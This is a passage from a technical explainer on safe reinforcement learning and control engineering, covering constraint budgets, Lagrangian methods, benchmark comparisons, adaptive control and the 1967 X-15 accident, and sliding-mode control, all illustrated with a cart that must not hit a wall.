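But the budget still applies to an average. Two policies can both have an expected cost of 25 violations per run if one violates 25 times in every run and the other violates 1,000 times in one run out of 40 and never in the rest. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways to state a safety constraint. The bound on expected total cost is among the most popular. The cart's wall needs a much stricter one, which holds at every step with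 probability 1. One inequality they use connects averages to individual runs:

P(at least one violation) ≤ E[number of violations].

A budget averaging 0.01 violations per run guarantees that at most one run in a hundred contains a violation, but a budget of 25 doesn't limit the share of runs with violations, because it only caps the probability of a violation at 25, and no probability exceeds 1.

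Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the designer directly limit the probability of any violation. They prove that if training starts from a safe policy, then with high probability the policy stays within the limit throughout training, up to a bias in the estimates and a sampling error. By their formula, keeping the sampling error to one percentage point with 99.9% confidence requires more than 160,000 trial runs for each training update, and this number grows with the number of trained parameters. They trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone in simulation and ran them on the real machines without further training, though they acknowledge that the version of the method they used does not meet some of the theory's assumptions.

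Multiplier methods also tend to exceed the budget while they learn. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the ideal multiplier for a fixed policy is zero until the average cost passes the budget, so the penalty starts only after a violation. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed that the usual multiplier update acts as an integral controller, which overshoots and oscillates. They added proportional and derivative terms to damp both. On a simulated driving task, *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports violation rates during training of 90% for the usual update, 85% for the PID version and 50% for its own version.

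So and Fan note that when the budget is zero, the multiplier λ can only increase, because the measured cost is never below the budget. As long as some violation remains, λ keeps growing, and the training gradients grow with it until learning becomes unstable. Other researchers give each state its own multiplier, computed by a second network, so that safe states cannot offset dangerous ones. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such a network amplifies the oscillations.

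### Benchmark results

OpenAI's Safety Gym made this kind of comparison common in 2019. Tomilin and colleagues built a benchmark that runs on graphics processors and is fast enough for much longer experiments. They compared plain PPO with seven constrained or penalised methods on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. They trained each method for 500 million steps, usually from ten different random starts, and tested each final policy on 128 episodes. The limit was a cost of 25 per episode. At the easiest level, the results for PPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a trained multiplier, were as follows.

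| Task | PPO reward | PPO cost | PPO-Lagrangian reward | PPO-Lagrangian cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid under a speed limit | 5,376 | 1,153 | 2,443 | 12 |
| Humanoid under a low ceiling | 5,230 | 20 | 2,793 | 6 |
| Two-legged walker on a path with hazards | 8,262 | 15 | 8,974 | 17 |
| Six-legged robot with two feet off the ground | 16.8 | 60 | 15.5 | 10 |
| Collecting goals among hazards | 36.6 | 100 | 34.3 | 25 |
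| Pushing a block among hazards | 64.5 | 228 | 26.6 | 18 |
| Circling inside a boundary | 127.0 | 45 | 89.9 | 25.3 |
| Two-link arm among hazards | 205.9 | 85 | 100.2 | 24 |

The amount of reward lost by enforcing a limit varies widely. For the humanoid under a speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian earns less than half of PPO's reward. For the robot that collects goals, it reduces the constraint cost by three quarters and loses only 6% of the reward. On the path with hazards, PPO stays within the limit without being trained to.

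PPO stayed within the budget on two of the eight tasks at the easiest level, one at the middle level and none at the hardest. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within it on seven, eight and eight tasks at the same levels, but sometimes only by failing to do the task. At the hardest level, for example, the six-legged robot's reward was zero. PPO with a fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost stayed within the budget on seven, three and two tasks. That penalty was too weak for pushing the block, where the cost was 151 even at the easiest level. It was stronger than necessary for the humanoid's speed limit, where the cost fell to 1 and the reward was lower than PPO-Lagrangian's.

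Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost is below a budget of 25, so a safe policy in this table may still touch hazards in every episode. Three of the four constrained methods whose training they examined exceeded the budget on the humanoid speed task during training, although all four met it at the end. When they varied the budget for PPO-Lagrangian, lowering it from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it.

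In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained PPO with 25 fixed Lagrange multipliers on eight tasks and plotted reward against safety cost. The slope of the curve is the extra reward per unit of allowed cost. On a task that rewards circling, the curve is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it, so a limit of 10 reduces performance far more than a limit of 50.

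They also compared the best fixed multiplier with two automatic updates, at two cost limits per task. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the average cost over ten runs exceeded the limit, often only slightly. Some averages below the limit also came with wide variation between runs. On a running task with a limit of 400, the fixed multiplier averaged a cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428, so some runs must have gone far over the limit. The whole study took 2,480 training runs, and no method was consistently the best.

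Enforcing the limit outside the learned policy can give both better safety and better performance than training the policy with a penalty. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a network chooses how long to wait before the next control update, and a hard override (a form of safety filter) intervenes when the wait would be unsafe. The override prevented all violations by construction. When the researchers replaced it with a trained penalty, violations reached 35% on a simulated quadrotor. Across three tasks, the penalised versions also performed 21–52% worse on time between updates, the measure they were supposed to improve. The researchers argue that a network with only a penalty has to choose its waits cautiously, while one with an override can choose long waits.

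### Margins, exact penalties and shared objectives

In practice, engineers usually avoid running a machine exactly at its limit by tuning against a tighter constraint. Tuning the fastest cart as if the wall were at 40 mm instead of 50 mm leaves a centimetre of room and raises the arrival time only slightly, from 0.69 s to 0.73 s.

How much protection a margin gives depends on how it is chosen. In model predictive control, the controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead. Brunke and colleagues describe a form that computes its margin from a bound on the disturbance. It keeps the planned state far enough from the limit that the real state is guaranteed to stay within the limit, as long as the bound is correct. Mestres and colleagues similarly suggest tightening their constraint by the estimation error. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train to a stricter limit than the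 one they need, given how much individual runs vary. That would make violations less likely but would not rule them out.

A finite penalty can also keep the cart within the limit if nothing is random. Suppose the penalty is proportional to how far the cart goes past the limit. If its weight exceeds the multiplier, the penalty for going past the limit always outweighs the gain, so the optimum is exactly at the limit. This is called an exact penalty. For the fastest cart without a push, any weight above about 3.5 s per metre is enough. A squared penalty is not exact because it is almost flat near the limit, so the gain from a small violation always outweighs the penalty.

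When the process is random, a finite penalty no longer enforces the limit exactly. In the set-point example, suppose the penalty is κ for each unit above L. With no spread, any κ above 1 keeps the process at the limit. With the Gaussian spread, the best operator violates the limit on a fraction 1/κ of the steps, so even κ = 100 leaves a violation on one step in a hundred. Mestres and colleagues use an exact penalty in their convergence proof, but they apply it to the constraint on the expected value, which is not random once the policy's parameters are fixed.

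The conflict disappears when the objective and the limit concern the same quantity. If the designer minimises the largest value x reaches in any run, under any push the cart may meet, then every setting that scores below 0.05 m is safe by definition. A training method by So and Fan includes such a maximum. It minimises whichever is larger, the worst constraint value along the run or the total cost minus an adjustable allowance. In simulations that included an F-16 flying close to the ground, the resulting controllers were at least as safe as those of existing methods. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) defines a robot's task entirely through constraints, with no separate reward to trade against them.

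*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (2022) gives conditions on the cost function under which a bound on the total cost implies that the state is safe. If the cart starts at the target and never moves faster than 0.4 m/s, reaching the wall adds at least 0.05³/(3 × 0.4), or about 0.0001, to the integral of x². Any run with a smaller J has therefore stayed clear of the wall. This threshold is very strict, though. With k = 20 and c = 10, a cart under the steady push stays 25 mm short of the wall, but its J passes 0.0001 within a second. The bound also has to hold for each run, so a designer who minimises the average J would still have to check the worst run.

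## Self-tuning gains and the X-15 accident

In the examples so far, the gains stayed fixed while the machine ran. An adaptive controller adjusts them, usually to keep performance high as conditions change. If the adjustment rule doesn't account for part of the plant, it can raise the gains until the real loop is unstable.

Suppose a tuner on the cart keeps increasing the spring gain k to reduce the effect of the push, and sets the damper to c = 2√k, which on the model gives the fastest return without overshoot. A steady push of 0.5 N displaces the cart by 0.5/k, so a larger k always looks better, and on the model every positive k is stable. But a real motor takes time to respond. If its force F lags the command u by 0.1 s, so that

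0.1 dF/dt = u − F,

the loop is stable only if c is greater than 0.1k. With c = 2√k, k must therefore stay below 400 N/m. (This ignores the motor's 2 N limit.) At k = 400 the push moves the cart's balance point by only 1.25 mm, but the cart oscillates about that point three times a second and never settles. Above 400 the oscillation grows. The formula 0.5/k shows nothing unusual at 400, so a tuner that relies on the model goes straight past it.

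### How the MH-96 set its gains

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 released it at 45,000 feet, and it could climb above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air for the control surfaces to act on. Dynamic pressure, which determines how much force a deflected surface produces, ranged from nearly zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot, according to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971). No single gain suits that whole range. On two of the three aircraft, the pilot selected the damper gains. The third, the X-15-3, had the MH-96, an adaptive controller built by Minneapolis-Honeywell.

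The MH-96 measured how fast the aircraft was rotating. It turned the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of rotation, using a simple lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. It multiplied the difference between the desired and measured rates by a gain, and used the result to move the tail surfaces. Pitch, roll and yaw each had their own gain, although the yaw axis had no electrical input from the pilot.

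High gain served performance because it made the response depend less on the air. Let q be the rate of rotation, q_m the desired rate, b the effectiveness of the control surface and a the aircraft's own damping:

dq/dt = −aq + bK(q_m − q).

The rate settles at a fraction bK/(a + bK) of the rate the pilot asked for. When bK is 20 times a, the fraction is 95%, and halving b reduces it only to 91%. When bK equals a, the fraction is 50%, and halving b reduces it to 33%.

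The highest usable gain depends on b too, and the MH-96 found it by experiment. It raised each gain until the loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability, measured the size of the oscillation, and lowered the gain if it exceeded a preset level. Engineers call this self-sustaining oscillation a limit cycle. The MH-96's engineers set its frequency above the aircraft's natural frequency and below the lowest frequency at which the structure would flex. Unlike the tuner on the cart, the MH-96 didn't need a model to find where instability began, but it had to operate close to instability all the time.

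The self-tuning gains worked well for years. NASA found that the X-15-3 responded almost identically at nearly all aerodynamic flight conditions, and that its designers had not needed accurate aerodynamic data beforehand. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky report in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that pilots generally rated the X-15-3 as highly as the other two aircraft or higher, especially during re-entry.

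NASA also listed two weaknesses. First, pilot commands and stray signals could look like an oscillation and lower the gain at a bad time. Second, the gain sometimes rose above its critical value in flight, and mechanical imperfections and electrical saturation then made the aircraft's motion diverge. Re-entry makes this second problem more likely. In thin air the MH-96 drove its gains to their maximum. As the air thickens during descent, b rises and those gains become too high unless the controller lowers them in time. High gain also caused trouble in the earlier dampers, which were not adaptive. Tremant (1962), in *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System*, described their limit cycles, mainly in roll.

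### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was flying the X-15-3 on its 65th flight. The timeline below follows *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* by Barshi, Statler and Orr. Times are in minutes and seconds after release from the B-52.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | At about 90,000 feet, arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbs the electrical system. The disturbance lasts until 3:46. |
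| 1:21 | Adams reports that the malfunction lights for the flight-data computer and instruments are on. |
| 1:27 | He switches his attitude indicator to a second display mode and takes more of his flight data from the inertial system, with the lights still on. |
| 1:33–1:53 | In a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, the aircraft banks further than specified and starts to yaw slowly to the right. |
| 2:21 | Adams reports that he has lost the pitch and roll dampers. |
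| 2:58 | He takes direct control of the small rocket thrusters with the left-hand stick. |
| 3:32 | He describes the controls as "squirrelly". |
| 3:54 | He reports a spin. |
| 4:23 | After three turns, the aircraft comes out of the spin into a 45-degree inverted dive. |
| 4:30 | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle and drives the control surfaces to their limits of travel at their maximum rate, 26 degrees per second. |
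| 4:47 | The aircraft starts to break up. |

The limit cycle began seven seconds after the spin ended, so it can't have caused the spin. But Barshi and colleagues blame it for the break-up, because the rapid movement of the control surfaces overloaded the structure. They also note that the MH-96 was known to oscillate near maximum gain, and that its design let a fault in the controller interfere with the pilot's commands.

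Most of what led to the spin lay outside the self-tuning gains. The electrical disturbance came from an experiment that did not have to be tested for the flight environment, because management did not class it as critical. While the disturbance lasted, Adams had no reliable control. His main attitude instrument was in a rarely used mode, but his responses suggest that he read it as if it were in its usual mode after he moved to the left-hand stick. He had no backup source of reliable data at high altitude, and his workload was extremely high. Ground controllers knew about the warning lights and could see that the telemetry was erratic, yet at 3:18 they told him that he was in good shape. Barshi and colleagues think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared.

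Adams's workload also affected the last stage. He was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he changed sticks, but the evidence indicates that he forgot. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the limit cycle. The accident board had speculated that he was prone to spatial disorientation, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that this affected his flying during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

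Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describe the X-15 accident as the first and only fatal aerospace accident to the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, found from reconstructed flight data that the electrical, control and instrument failures acted together, partly by affecting the pilot's decisions, so the accident is not a clear case of adaptive control failing by itself.

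### Reconstructing the accident

In 2008, Dydek and colleagues asked whether the controller and a single fault could produce much the same sequence of events. They built a simulation with six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for rotation, using aerodynamic data from flight tests, wind tunnels and theory. They rebuilt the MH-96 from published descriptions and replaced the pilot with a PID loop on altitude and speed. Without a fault, the altitude error was generally less than 1% of the maximum altitude, and the speed error less than 3% of the maximum speed.

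The simulation represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the run. The aircraft's heading drifted, stayed around 15 degrees for a while and then drifted further. Near its peak altitude, the aircraft left its planned path and entered a spinning dive, with the adaptive gains in a limit cycle. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing rocking or the recovery from the spin.

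The researchers then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller. It starts from LQR gains computed for ten flight conditions and adds an adaptive correction to restore the designed behaviour after a fault. It accounts for the actuators' limits and includes a term that pulls its adjustable parameters back if their combined size exceeds a set limit. With the same fault, this controller followed the planned path nearly as well as it did without the fault, although the actuators spent long periods at or near their limits.

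The simulation shows that a fault of this kind could have made the rebuilt MH-96 fail even if the pilot had misread no display, but not that such a fault occurred. Dydek and colleagues chose the 80% loss without recorded flight data and applied it for the rest of the run, whereas the real disturbance lasted less than three minutes. They also expect their model to lose accuracy soon after the dive begins, which is when the real limit cycle began. Their claim that modern controllers would have completed all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safely goes well beyond what a test of one trajectory and one fault can support. Because the new controller differs from the MH-96 in many ways, the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

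The number of adjustable parameters was not the problem. The MH-96 varied three, while the redesigned controller varies at least 18, because it weights five or more measured states and a constant for each of three control inputs. Having few parameters makes a controller easier to check, but the MH-96's three gains could still reach values at which the aircraft was unstable, and its tuning method deliberately brought them close to those values.

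### An adaptive law with a proof

The MH-96 had no stability proof. In the following decades, theorists developed adaptive laws with stability proofs, but in 1982 Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed that such a law could still go unstable on a plant only slightly different from the one in the proof.

With its usual numbers, their counterexample starts from the plant dy/dt = −y + 2u. The output y should follow a reference model, dy_m/dt = −3y_m + 3r, where r is the command. The controller is

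u = k_r r − k_y y,

and the plant matches the model exactly when k_y = 1 and k_r = 1.5. The controller doesn't know these values, so it adjusts both gains using the error e = y − y_m:

dk_y/dt = γey, dk_r/dt = −γer.

Here γ is the speed of adaptation, not a discount factor. The proof uses the function

V = ½e² + [(k_y − 1)² + (k_r − 1.5)²]/γ.

In the derivative of V, all terms containing the unknown gain errors cancel, leaving dV/dt = −3e². So V never increases, the gains stay bounded, and the error goes to zero for any bounded command.

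A fast, well-damped lag can be added between the control and the plant, with the transfer function 229/(s² + 30s + 229), where s stands for differentiation. The lag has little effect when the gains are fixed at their ideal values. But it makes the loop unstable when k_y exceeds about 17, whereas the original plant was stable for every positive k_y.

A small disturbance is enough to take k_y there. Suppose the command is zero and a sensor error keeps the measured output from settling. The model's output is also zero, so e = y and

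dk_y/dt = γy².

A square is never negative, so k_y can only grow. If γ = 1 and the sensor error is a sine wave of amplitude 0.5 at 16.1 radians per second, k_y rises from 1 to 17 in about 40 seconds. Even a constant sensor error makes k_y grow without limit, though more slowly. This problem does not appear in the proof because the proof assumes no disturbance and a plant that can tolerate any gain the drift produces.

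A command at 16.1 radians per second can also make the gains drift, because the plant with the extra lag responds exactly half a cycle late at that frequency. With any constant gains, the output can only be in step with the command or exactly opposite to it, while the reference model lags the command by 79 degrees. The error therefore never settles at zero, and the law keeps changing the gains.

### The counterexample in flight

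In *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control* (2011), Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues reproduced the effect on a small unmanned aircraft. They left its commercial autopilot in place and added an adaptive loop that adjusted the turn-rate command. To imitate unmodelled dynamics, they passed the measured turn rate through a software filter with a natural frequency of 1.5 radians per second and a damping ratio of 0.45. This was a harsher test than the original because the extra dynamics were less damped and acted at frequencies where the aircraft responds.

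The first controller flown was a conventional adaptive one with four adjustable parameters. With the filter and a command oscillating at 1.6 radians per second, the parameters drifted and the controller demanded turn rates of more than 100 degrees per second, although the command's amplitude was only 7. In an earlier laboratory test with the flight hardware, limits inside the autopilot had kept such demands from putting the aircraft into an abnormal flight condition. The parameters also diverged slowly in flight without the filter.

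The researchers then flew an L1 adaptive controller, which estimates the combined effect of everything the model leaves out as a single signal, σ̂. It compares the measured turn rate y with a prediction ŷ:

dŷ/dt = −1.5ŷ + 1.5(u + σ̂), dσ̂/dt = 30,000(y − ŷ).

The controller keeps the estimate σ̂ between −1 and +1 radian per second, passes it through a low-pass filter and subtracts the result from the command. The estimate changes very quickly, but the filter's bandwidth is 0.6 radians per second, so the aircraft receives only the slow part of the correction. The name L1 comes from the L1 norm used in the stability condition. This norm is the largest factor by which a system can amplify the peak of a signal. In this design, the condition holds as long as the part of the uncertainty that depends on y changes by no more than 0.9 times any change in y.

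This controller stayed stable when the command oscillated at 1.6 radians per second. It followed the constant part of the command but tracked the oscillation poorly, because 1.6 is far above the filter's bandwidth. It tracked well at 0.3 radians per second and got steadily worse at higher frequencies. In one flight the researchers let the conventional controller go unstable and then switched to L1, which restored stability in about 1.5 seconds. Turbulence once pushed σ̂ to its bounds and caused about three seconds of small oscillations.

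While σ̂ is within its bounds, every equation in the controller is linear with constant coefficients, so the controller acts as a fixed linear filter. This probably explains much of its predictability. Dobrokhodov and colleagues say that L1 control solves the problem Rohrs and colleagues raised, because adaptation can be fast without reducing robustness. Performance still suffers, though, because the controller gives up accurate tracking above the filter's bandwidth.

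Adaptation isn't always necessary, either. In a laboratory test, the researchers locked the left aileron at 6 degrees. The ordinary autopilot recovered by itself in about 20 seconds, and L1 in 15. The conventional adaptive controller also took about 20 seconds, but it went unstable when the aileron was released. L1 helped more in a piloted simulation of a NASA transport model, described by Xargay, Hovakimyan and colleagues in *L1 Adaptive Flight Control System*. With its natural pitch stability removed entirely, the aircraft was still predictable to the pilot under L1, but close to uncontrollable under the LQR-based controller. Xargay and colleagues call these results preliminary because the pilot had no training or repeat runs.

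### What the other remedies cost

The simplest remedy for drift is to adapt more slowly. In the Rohrs example, reducing γ from 1 to 0.1 postpones the instability from about 40 seconds to more than six minutes but doesn't prevent it. It also makes the controller ten times slower to respond to a real fault.

A dead zone stops adaptation whenever the error is smaller than a threshold. If the gains start at their ideal values, a threshold of 0.6 would stop the drift in the example, because the sensor error produces a measured error of only about 0.53. The designer has to know how large the disturbance can be, and the controller never corrects a real error below the threshold.

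Leakage pulls the gains back towards zero. One version, σ-modification, subtracts σk_y from the rate of change of k_y. With σ = 0.075, which Dobrokhodov and colleagues used in their own setup, k_y in the example settles at about 2.2. If the amplitude of the sensor error rises from 0.5 to just over 0.6, the leak is too weak and k_y becomes unstable as before. Leakage also moves the gains away from their ideal values when nothing is wrong. Another version, e-modification, reduces this effect by making the leak proportional to the size of the error. In the flight test it kept the aircraft stable, but the aircraft could no longer follow even the constant part of the command.

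Projection stops a gain from leaving a range fixed in advance. With an upper bound of 10, k_y in the example drifts up to 10 and stays there. The loop remains stable but amplifies the sensor error by a factor of 2.4. If the ideal gain lies outside the range, the plant can't match the reference model. The designer also has to show that the loop is safe across the whole range and while the gains are changing, because a loop that is stable at every fixed gain can be unstable when the gain varies.

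For the idealised cart, the safe range given earlier (k = 20 and c at least 9) stays safe even while a tuner varies c. The quantity

w = v + 4.5(x − 0.025)

is negative at the start. Whenever it reaches zero, the equation of motion makes its rate of change zero or negative for any push up to 0.5 N, so w never becomes positive. The cart therefore never passes x = 0.025 m, halfway to the wall. The price is that the tuner can't use the gains with the lowest J. With c = 10, J is about 6% higher.

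## How sliding-mode control guarantees a bound

In sliding-mode control, the designer chooses a motion that ends safely at the target, and the controller holds the machine to it by rapidly switching a strong motor force. The designer has to know how large a disturbance can get, but not what form it takes. According to IEEE's *Sliding Mode Control*, Vadim Utkin and his collaborators developed the method in the Soviet Union in the 1960s and 1970s.

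### The sliding variable

For the cart, combine velocity and position into one number,

s = v + λx,

where λ is a positive rate per second (not the Lagrange multiplier used earlier). Engineers call s the sliding variable. Whenever s is zero, v = −λx, so x shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt). A cart that starts to the left of the target then approaches it without ever passing it. The push d does not appear in this equation, so it has no effect on the motion as long as the controller can keep s at zero.

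The simplest controller uses the full force of the motor in whichever direction reduces s:

u = −2·sign(s).

Because the acceleration is u + d, the sliding variable changes at the rate

ds/dt = λv + u + d.

Multiplying by s and using the fact that d is at most 0.5 N in size gives

s·ds/dt ≤ −(2 − 0.5 − λ|v|)·|s|.

If 2 exceeds 0.5 + λ|v|, the right side is negative and s moves towards zero from either side. This is the reaching condition, and it makes ½s² a Lyapunov function. It is a stronger one than usual because the speed at which s approaches zero does not shrink with s. If the bracket is always at least η, s reaches zero within |s(0)|/η seconds. It then stays there because the force pushes it back whichever way it moves.

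With λ = 2 and the standard start, s begins at −0.4. The motor drives the cart forwards, so λv is positive and makes s rise faster. The rate is at least 1.5, so s reaches zero within 0.27 seconds under any allowed push. From then on, x decays at rate λ. The proof uses only the 0.5 N bound on the push, so the push may be constant, oscillate or depend on the cart's speed.

While s stays at zero, the rapidly switching force averages −λv − d, which engineers call the equivalent control. Under a steady 0.5 N push, the controller applies +2 N to a cart at rest on the target for 37.5% of the time and −2 N for the rest. The average is −0.5 N, which cancels the push without the controller having measured it. *Introduction* (Shtessel, 2014) simulates a unit mass under a push of sin(2t). A spring and damper only bring the mass near the target, while a sliding-mode controller makes its position and velocity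 converge to zero.

### How large λ can be

A larger λ makes x decay faster, so a designer would raise λ to improve performance. But a larger λ also makes the reaching condition harder to meet, because λ|v| grows and the motor's force does not.

Take a steady 0.5 N push towards the wall and the standard start. The motor and the push together accelerate the cart at 2.5 m/s². Let y be its distance from the target when s first reaches zero. The cart has then covered 0.2 − y, so

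v² = 5(0.2 − y) = 1 − 5y.

It is also on the line v = λy, which gives λ²y² = 1 − 5y. Three values of λ follow from this equation.

The cart starts sliding at once if λv is at most 1.5 when it reaches the line. At the limit, λ²y = 1.5, so 1.5y = 1 − 5y. This gives y = 0.154 m and λ = 3.12.

With a larger λ, the cart crosses the line and s becomes positive. The motor reverses, but the push works against the motor, so the cart brakes at only 1.5 m/s² and needs v²/3 metres to stop. It stops exactly at the target if λ²y² = 3y, which gives y = 0.125 m and λ = 4.90.

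Beyond that, the cart overshoots by v²/3 − y, which equals (1 − 8y)/3. Setting the overshoot equal to the 0.05 m between the target and the wall gives y = 0.106 m and λ = 6.44.

| λ (per second) | Distance from target when s first reaches zero | λv at that moment | What the cart does | Furthest x | Time to settle within 1 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.175 m | 0.70 | slides at once | does not pass 0 | 1.57 s |
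| 3.12 | 0.154 m | 1.50 | just slides at once | does not pass 0 | 1.07 s |
| 4 | 0.139 m | 2.22 | crosses the line, then slides | does not pass 0 | 0.86 s |
| 4.90 | 0.125 m | 3.00 | stops at the target | 0 | 0.54 s |
| 6 | 0.111 m | 4.00 | overshoots | 0.037 m | 0.99 s |
| 6.44 | 0.106 m | 4.41 | just touches the wall | 0.050 m | 1.07 s |
| 10 | 0.078 m | 7.81 | hits the wall | 0.125 m | 1.26 s |

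As before, the positions and times are those the cart would have without the wall. A steady push towards the wall is the worst case from this start, because the cart then arrives as fast as possible and brakes as slowly as possible. The three limits on λ therefore also hold for varying pushes.

The reaching condition provides the guarantee up to 3.12. The braking calculation proves that the cart still misses the wall between 3.12 and 6.44, but it applies only to this starting state.

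A tuner that sees only performance can easily go past 6.44. If it minimises the time to settle within 1 cm on a model without the push, it chooses λ = 6.8, where the cart overshoots by exactly 1 cm and settles in 0.51 s. Under the push, the same setting would take the cart to 0.060 m, past the wall. Restricting the tuner to λ ≤ 3.12 keeps the cart safe for every λ it can choose, but the best settling time without the push rises to 1.09 s. (This assumes that λ stays fixed during a run. Changing it adds a further term to ds/dt.)

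The control law does not account for the wall. A cart that starts at x = −0.05 m and moves towards the wall at 0.6 m/s needs 0.12 m to stop against the push, but the wall is only 0.10 m away. No choice of λ can prevent that collision, so the designer has to exclude such starts or build the limit into the design.

Textbooks usually add a term that cancels λv:

u = −λv − ρ·sign(s).

The switching gain ρ then only has to exceed the bound on the disturbance. *The Bode Plots for Sliding-Mode Control Design* (Pérez-Ventura, 2025) gives this condition as necessary and sufficient. The designer still can't make λ arbitrarily large, because the motor has to supply the cancelling force. In Shtessel's example, ρ is 2, but the controller's initial force is 5 because the mass starts at 2 m/s and λ is 1.5. If the actuator saturates below 5, the condition on ρ alone no longer guarantees sliding.

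### Chattering

To hold s at exactly zero, the force would have to switch infinitely often. A real controller switches a little late each time, so s passes zero before the force reverses, and the machine zigzags around the line. Engineers call this chattering. According to Pérez-Ventura, it causes mechanical wear, heat in the power electronics and, at worst, structural damage from resonance. *Sliding mode control*, a university course text on servo drives, adds that only a few engineers have achieved the theoretical robustness in practice.

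Pérez-Ventura simulates the equation ds/dt = f − u with a switching gain of 5 and a disturbance f of at most 1. With an ideal actuator, s falls from 1 to zero within 0.25 seconds without overshoot. With an actuator that responds like two 0.05-second lags in series, s overshoots and then oscillates indefinitely, about three times a second. Under a constant disturbance of 1, the oscillation has an amplitude of 0.16 and is centred 0.045 away from zero.

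*Chattering analysis of Lipschitz continuous sliding-mode controllers* (Martínez-Fuentes, Pérez Ventura and Fridman, 2020) studies a controller that switches the rate of change of its command. The loop equations for that controller are the same as the cart's, so the paper's results also describe how such lags affect the cart. If the motor has two lags of μ seconds each, the paper's approximation predicts an oscillation at √(1 − 2μλ)/μ radians per second, and a loss of stability when λ reaches 1/(2μ).

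With λ = 2, μ = 0.05 and no push, the cart settles into a swing of about 4 mm each way. A steady push towards the wall shifts the centre of the swing by 14 mm, so the cart reaches about 19 mm past the target. With μ = 0.1 it would swing to more than 60 mm and hit the wall, even though λ = 2 is well inside the safe range under the ideal analysis.

Switching also scores poorly on the cart's performance objective, J. The motor always applies 2 N, so the effort term 0.01u² alone adds 0.12 to J over three seconds. The total is about 0.13, compared with 0.018 for the best spring and damper. Switching is less of a drawback in some machines. *Sliding mode control*, a course chapter from the University of Siena, notes that the voltage driving an electric motor often switches at high frequency anyway.

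### The boundary layer

The usual way to reduce chattering is to replace the jump at s = 0 with a slope. Within a thin band, the boundary layer, the force is proportional to s. With a half-width of 0.05 m/s,

u = −2s/0.05 when |s| ≤ 0.05, and u = −2·sign(s) outside.

At the edge of the band the motor still applies its full force, so the reaching condition still keeps s from leaving. Inside the band, s no longer has to go to zero, so the guarantee becomes |s| ≤ 0.05. Since dx/dt = s − λx, x must be falling whenever it exceeds 0.05/λ. With λ = 2, the cart can therefore go no further than 0.025 m past the target, half the distance to the wall. The Siena chapter gives the general result that a bound δ on s bounds the error by δ/λ.

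Inside the band, the control law is just a spring and a damper again. With λ = 2 it is

u = −80x − 40v,

so a steady 0.5 N push shifts the resting point by 0.5/80, or 6 mm. In the ideal version the cart never passes the target at all. In exchange for giving up that exactness, the force is continuous, and J without a push falls from 0.13 to 0.021.

The band must also be wide enough for the actuator. With the 0.05 m/s band, the loop is stable only if each of the two motor lags is shorter than 0.042 s. Doubling the width to 0.1 m/s raises that limit to 0.071 s, but the bound on x also doubles to 0.05 m, which leaves no room before the wall. Levant (2021), in *SISO Sliding Mode Control 2019*, warns that a very thin band lets small, fast measurement noise cause hard chattering.

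### Integral sliding mode

Until s reaches zero, the push still affects the motion. Integral sliding mode removes this first phase. The controller adds a switching term to an ordinary control law u₀:

u = u₀ − ρ·sign(z), where z = v − v(0) − ∫u₀ dt.

The variable z is the difference between the cart's actual velocity and the velocity it would have if only u₀ acted on it. It starts at zero and changes at the rate d − ρ·sign(z), so it stays at zero if ρ exceeds 0.5 N. *Robust data-driven model-reference control of linear perturbed systems via sliding mode generation* (2026) uses the same construction and states the general condition that the switching gain ρ must exceed the worst disturbance.

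The cart then moves exactly as the model without a push predicts. Under u₀ alone, with k = 7 and c = 3.74, a steady push would move the resting point to 0.071 m, past the wall. With a switching term of 0.6 N added, the cart overshoots by 9 mm however the push varies. The total force never exceeds 2 N, because u₀ peaks at 1.4 N.

With the cost x² + v² + u², staying within 12% of the optimum was enough to keep the unpushed cart off the wall. With integral sliding mode, the same threshold holds for every push up to 0.5 N, provided the cost counts u₀ rather than the total force and the total force stays within 2 N. A low cost on the model then implies safety on the pushed cart, though still only from the standard start.

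The best gains in the first table of this cart's costs, k = 10 and c = 4.47, do not qualify because their u₀ starts at 2 N, which leaves no force to cancel the push. The controller also needs the starting velocity, and model errors, such as a wrong mass, count as part of the disturbance that ρ must exceed. The chattering remains, although the switching term is now 0.6 N instead of 2 N.

### Super-twisting control

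Another way to smooth the force is to switch its rate of change and let the motor apply the integral. Shtessel demonstrates this on the unit mass, but the controller needs the derivative of s as well as s itself. Super-twisting control, which Levant introduced in 1993, needs only s. On the cart, with a term that cancels λv, it is

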